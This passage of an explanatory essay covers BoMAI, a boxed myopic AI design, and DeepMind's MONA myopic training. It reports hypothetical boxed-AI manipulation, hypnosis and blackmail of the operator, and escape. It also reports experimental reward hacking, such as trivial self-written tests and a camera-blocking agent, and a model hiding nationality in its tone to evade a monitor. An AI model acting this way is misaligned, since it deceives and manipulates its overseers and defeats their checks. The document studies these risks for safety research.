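A model that predicts the reward the operator enters only has to track the room during an episode. It can treat the outside world as frozen and catch up afterwards, using the endless tape. A model that predicts tampering has to compute what the operator will do outside before it outputs the episode's rewards, which should take more memory. If it takes 20 more cells, the tampering model's weight is about a million times smaller when β is one half and 10<sup>20</sup> times smaller when β is one tenth.

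Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, made the penalty more precise. A Turing machine can store information in its internal states as well as on its tape, and doubling the number of states is as useful as adding one cell. The later version therefore penalizes ℓ + log<sub>2</sub>S, where S is the number of states. Otherwise, a model could have received a smaller penalty by using more states and a shorter tape.

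### The proof that BoMAI becomes unambitious

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if the reward it predicts for an episode does not depend on any effects that BoMAI's actions in that episode have outside the room. An AI that plans with a benign model therefore expects no extra reward from influencing the outside world. They prove that the probability of BoMAI eventually using only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

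The theorem relies on what they call the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model of the world. The proof then has three steps:

1. The model BoMAI chooses eventually becomes accurate enough for the assumption to apply.
2. If β is small enough, the chosen model very probably ends up using no more memory than the true model.
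3. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one must be benign.

The second step combines all the models that need more memory than the true one into a single rival. Making β smaller shrinks the rival's starting weight relative to the true model's. If the true model starts with 1,000 times the rival's weight, the probability that the rival will keep overtaking it forever is at most one in 1,000, because false models rarely predict the data much better than the true one does.

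The assumption sounds plausible, since modelling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But BoMAI has to predict the operator, who also thinks about the outside world. If the operator is imagining what will happen after leaving, an accurate model may already need much of the information that a non-benign model would use. The AI researcher David Krueger raised this objection to an earlier version of the assumption, which concerned computing time instead of memory. Cohen replied that the operator would not imagine everything that mattered outside, so a non-benign model would still need extra computation. The reply is reasonable, but the theorem requires it to be true of every sufficiently accurate model.

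Cohen and colleagues looked for preliminary evidence in ten simple control tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median and used the width of its widest layer as a rough measure of memory. Harder tasks generally had bigger networks. A task whose state took two numbers to describe had a network 20 units wide, while one that took 24 numbers had a network 1,600 units wide. But a task with three numbers had a network only eight units wide. These were the smallest networks people had submitted, so smaller ones might have worked. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that this settles the matter, and say that a better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

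### How long is "eventually"?

The theorem does not give a date by which BoMAI will be safe. BoMAI could use a dangerous model for its first million episodes and still satisfy the theorem, as long as it eventually stopped and nothing irreversible had happened by then.

A smaller β strengthens the final guarantee but may lengthen the wait. Suppose the true model needs a million cells and β is one tenth. The memory penalty alone divides its weight by 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>, so it needs about 3.3 million bits of evidence to catch up with an equally simple model that uses hardly any memory. Until then, BoMAI may rely on cruder models, and nobody has proved that those are benign.

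Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would probably be safe much earlier. The mentor could quickly teach BoMAI that opening the door ends its rewards. It would have to learn far more about the outside world, which it never sees directly, before it could plan anything dangerous there. The argument is weaker for an AI that, like today's language models, learns from human writing before being boxed.

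On the forum, Christiano questioned whether the safety proof needed any special treatment of memory. He pointed out that a bad model would lose weight each time it made a wrong prediction, so it could mislead the AI only a finite number of times. Cohen answered that he wanted a proof that did not rely on the AI trying dangerous actions and learning from the results. Christiano was not convinced that the design achieved this, since other bad models might cause trouble before the AI learned to reject them.

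The argument also depends on the physical assumptions that the room is opaque and that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs BoMAI. The memory penalty is meant to remove BoMAI's motive for tampering, but it can't protect the computer from a hardware fault or a malicious employee.

### What happens to the operator?

Cohen awarded $365 in prizes for good comments on his forum post. Several went to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Dai first objected to the word "benign" in the original title. BoMAI has no reason to seek power outside the room, but it would still take control of the operator's mind if that were the best way to get the maximum reward. Cohen replaced the word with "unambitious".

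Dai also pointed out that the rule about the door can reward bad advice. Suppose an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI says yes, the operator leaves and the rewards stop, so BoMAI can earn more reward by saying no. Dai later suggested letting the operator enter one reward for the whole episode, which would remove the incentive to keep the operator in the room. Cohen agreed that this would work.

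Manipulation is harder to prevent. Dai estimated a more than 90 per cent chance that BoMAI's best strategy would be hypnosis or something similar, if the episodes and answers were long enough. Dai worried most about BoMAI using a seductive set of ideas to persuade the operator to be generous to it. The operator might then leave the room and spread those ideas, doing lasting damage that BoMAI never aimed to cause.

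Cohen replied that a devoted operator would probably not be able to take over the world, and that BoMAI would have no reason to help. He thinks extreme outcomes are likely when a powerful AI aims for them and unlikely otherwise. This is a good reason to expect fewer disasters from BoMAI than from an ambitious AI. His argument is less reassuring about contagious ideas, because whatever makes an idea irresistible to the operator could also make it irresistible to other people.

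He also thought people could fix manipulation by trial and error, since a manipulated operator would not be a catastrophe. For example, a second person could watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of hypnosis. Dai objected that if people kept blocking one kind of manipulation and trying again, they would be more likely to come across a catastrophic kind. They disagree about whether a mistake inside the room can do irreversible harm outside it, and the theorem doesn't address this question.

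Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious concern than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gave it the maximum reward, and it would have no reason to prevent the damage after getting the reward. But it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defense requires an operator who understands the situation and hasn't already carried out part of BoMAI's plan without realizing it.

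Another commenter thought BoMAI might be safe for a different reason. As long as manipulating the operator was the easiest way to get the maximum reward, BoMAI would not try anything harder, such as breaking out. On this view, a stricter operator would make the AI more useful but also more dangerous. Cohen disagreed, because breaking out would earn BoMAI no reward if the room was secure. He accepted that the commenter would be right if the room was not secure.

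### Would the answers be any good?

Christiano's main complaint was that BoMAI would give "answers that look good to a human" instead of good ones, and that people who relied on it would soon fall behind others whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions. Cohen proposed using many episodes. A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside the box, and return better able to judge the next one. The researcher could also ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal.

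Dai noted that BoMAI would also make that argument as convincing as possible, whether or not it was right. The researcher would then need a reply to it, a reply to that reply, and so on. If every claim had two plausible objections, ten rounds would produce 1,024 lines of argument to check. Cohen expected operators to get better at recognizing bad reasoning, until reasoning correctly became a good way for BoMAI to convince them. Dai thought BoMAI might look for their blind spots instead. Neither could say which would happen without a superintelligence to test.

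For some tasks, a machine could replace the operator. Cohen suggested that BoMAI could propose a protein, and equipment could then make it, measure its effects and enter the reward. This would remove the person whom BoMAI might manipulate. But the sealed room would have to contain a laboratory that followed BoMAI's instructions, so the quality of the room's walls would matter much more.

### Agents inside a world-model

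The biggest prize, $120, went to Dai for a stranger objection. BoMAI searches through all possible programs for one that predicts its observations well. One such program might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent life evolves. If the simulated beings worked out that somebody was using their universe to make predictions, they could predict accurately until BoMAI relied on their program, then give false predictions to steer its actions. BoMAI would still seek only reward in the current episode, but the beings could have goals that extended far beyond the room.

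Cohen first replied that a program containing scheming beings would be slower than one that used the same prediction method without them. The draft gave slower programs less weight, so the program without the beings should get more. Dai answered that the program with the beings might be much shorter, because it could take a lot of code to write down a good method for predicting humans but very little to describe a universe whose inhabitants would eventually invent one. Christiano added that such beings could work out fast approximations themselves, while the other program would need all the approximations written into its code.

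Cohen estimated a chance of about one in five that simulated agents would at some point dominate BoMAI's predictions, which he considered very high for a risk of this kind. Christiano's point about wrong predictions applies here too, so the agents could interfere only a finite number of times, but even one interference might be enough.

The final design penalizes memory instead of time, which may not solve this problem. A model can use unlimited memory between episodes, so a simulated civilization could do most of its thinking then and store only a short list of instructions for the next episode. If the Space Requirements Assumption is true, such models are ruled out in the long run, but the theorem doesn't prevent them from causing trouble before then.

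Simulated beings also raise a moral problem. A commenter called cousin_it asked how BoMAI would avoid running simulations containing a lot of suffering. Cohen admitted that it wouldn't unless somebody added this feature.

Myopia might also fail if BoMAI could cooperate with itself across episodes. It would earn more in each episode if it had given up a little reward in the previous one to set up the scheme, so an unspoken agreement to do this might raise its reward in every episode. Cohen replied that BoMAI counts only what its actions cause in the current episode. It has no reason to keep such an agreement, because doing so can't change what it did in earlier episodes.

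### Training a myopic AI

BoMAI is myopic by definition, but developers of neural networks can only encourage myopia through training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a myopic training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to a high total reward, including rewards that come many steps later. An AI can therefore learn to do something in step one that lets it cheat in step five. MONA trains each action only on

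immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The AI can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. If cheating in step five earns a huge reward, that reward does nothing to reinforce step one.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not any later state or reward. Their proof uses the same kind of causal diagram as BoMAI's, but MONA's myopia is much stricter. BoMAI can plan a trick across a whole episode, such as gaining the operator's trust in step one to exploit it in step nine. MONA gives an AI no reward for setting up that trick, unless the overseer approves of the first step for some other reason.

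Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ten that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

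The second experiment was about hiding information from a monitor. A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers set up the data so that the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

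The ordinarily trained model scored higher than should have been possible without access to the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had hidden the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances with suspicion. Changing the nationality made its decisions much less accurate but barely affected those of the model trained with MONA.

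This is a small example of a covert channel like Lampson's, in which one step of a task passed a secret to the next in innocent-looking words. Nobody had told the model to do this, but the monitor may not have been the cause. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

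The third experiment used a grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. An agent gained 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The camera was meant to end the game when it saw a box go in, but an agent could block its view with one box and then push in both. An honest route of ten steps would earn 0.9 points, while a cheating route of 30 steps would earn 1.7. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while a fully myopic agent with good approval scores pushed in one box and stopped. With less reliable approval scores, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but some planning horizons still gave good results without cheating.

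### What myopic training leaves unsolved

The approval has to be a prediction, not a measurement of what happened. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model read the rewritten applications, and based the approval on its decisions. The model being trained again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because the fixed copy responded to that tone. An overseer who waits to see how well an action works out can therefore reward a trick without understanding it.

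MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. A boxed AI could cheat in the same way by sending a single message that manipulated the gatekeeper into giving it a high score. Developers would have to make each step small enough for people to judge reliably, and the steps may have to be very small if the AI is a superintelligence.

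Myopic training also doesn't guarantee a myopic AI. It removes one source of long-term scheming, but a network might acquire long-term goals elsewhere, such as from the human writing it first learned from. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a "character" of its own might cheat even if its training never rewarded cheating. BoMAI's theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the AI actually maximizes the current episode's reward.

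Myopia also limits an AI's performance. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance, so an AI trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation to avoid plans that nobody understands, since people often can't tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one until afterwards.

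The MONA paper advised developers in January 2025 not to use the method on current systems, because the possible harm was still limited and monitoring could catch most cheating. That advice is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026, in which agents acted against real people and one company took seven months to find a case in its own records. But those agents were useful because they could carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step, and MONA would make them depend on plans that an overseer could understand in advance.
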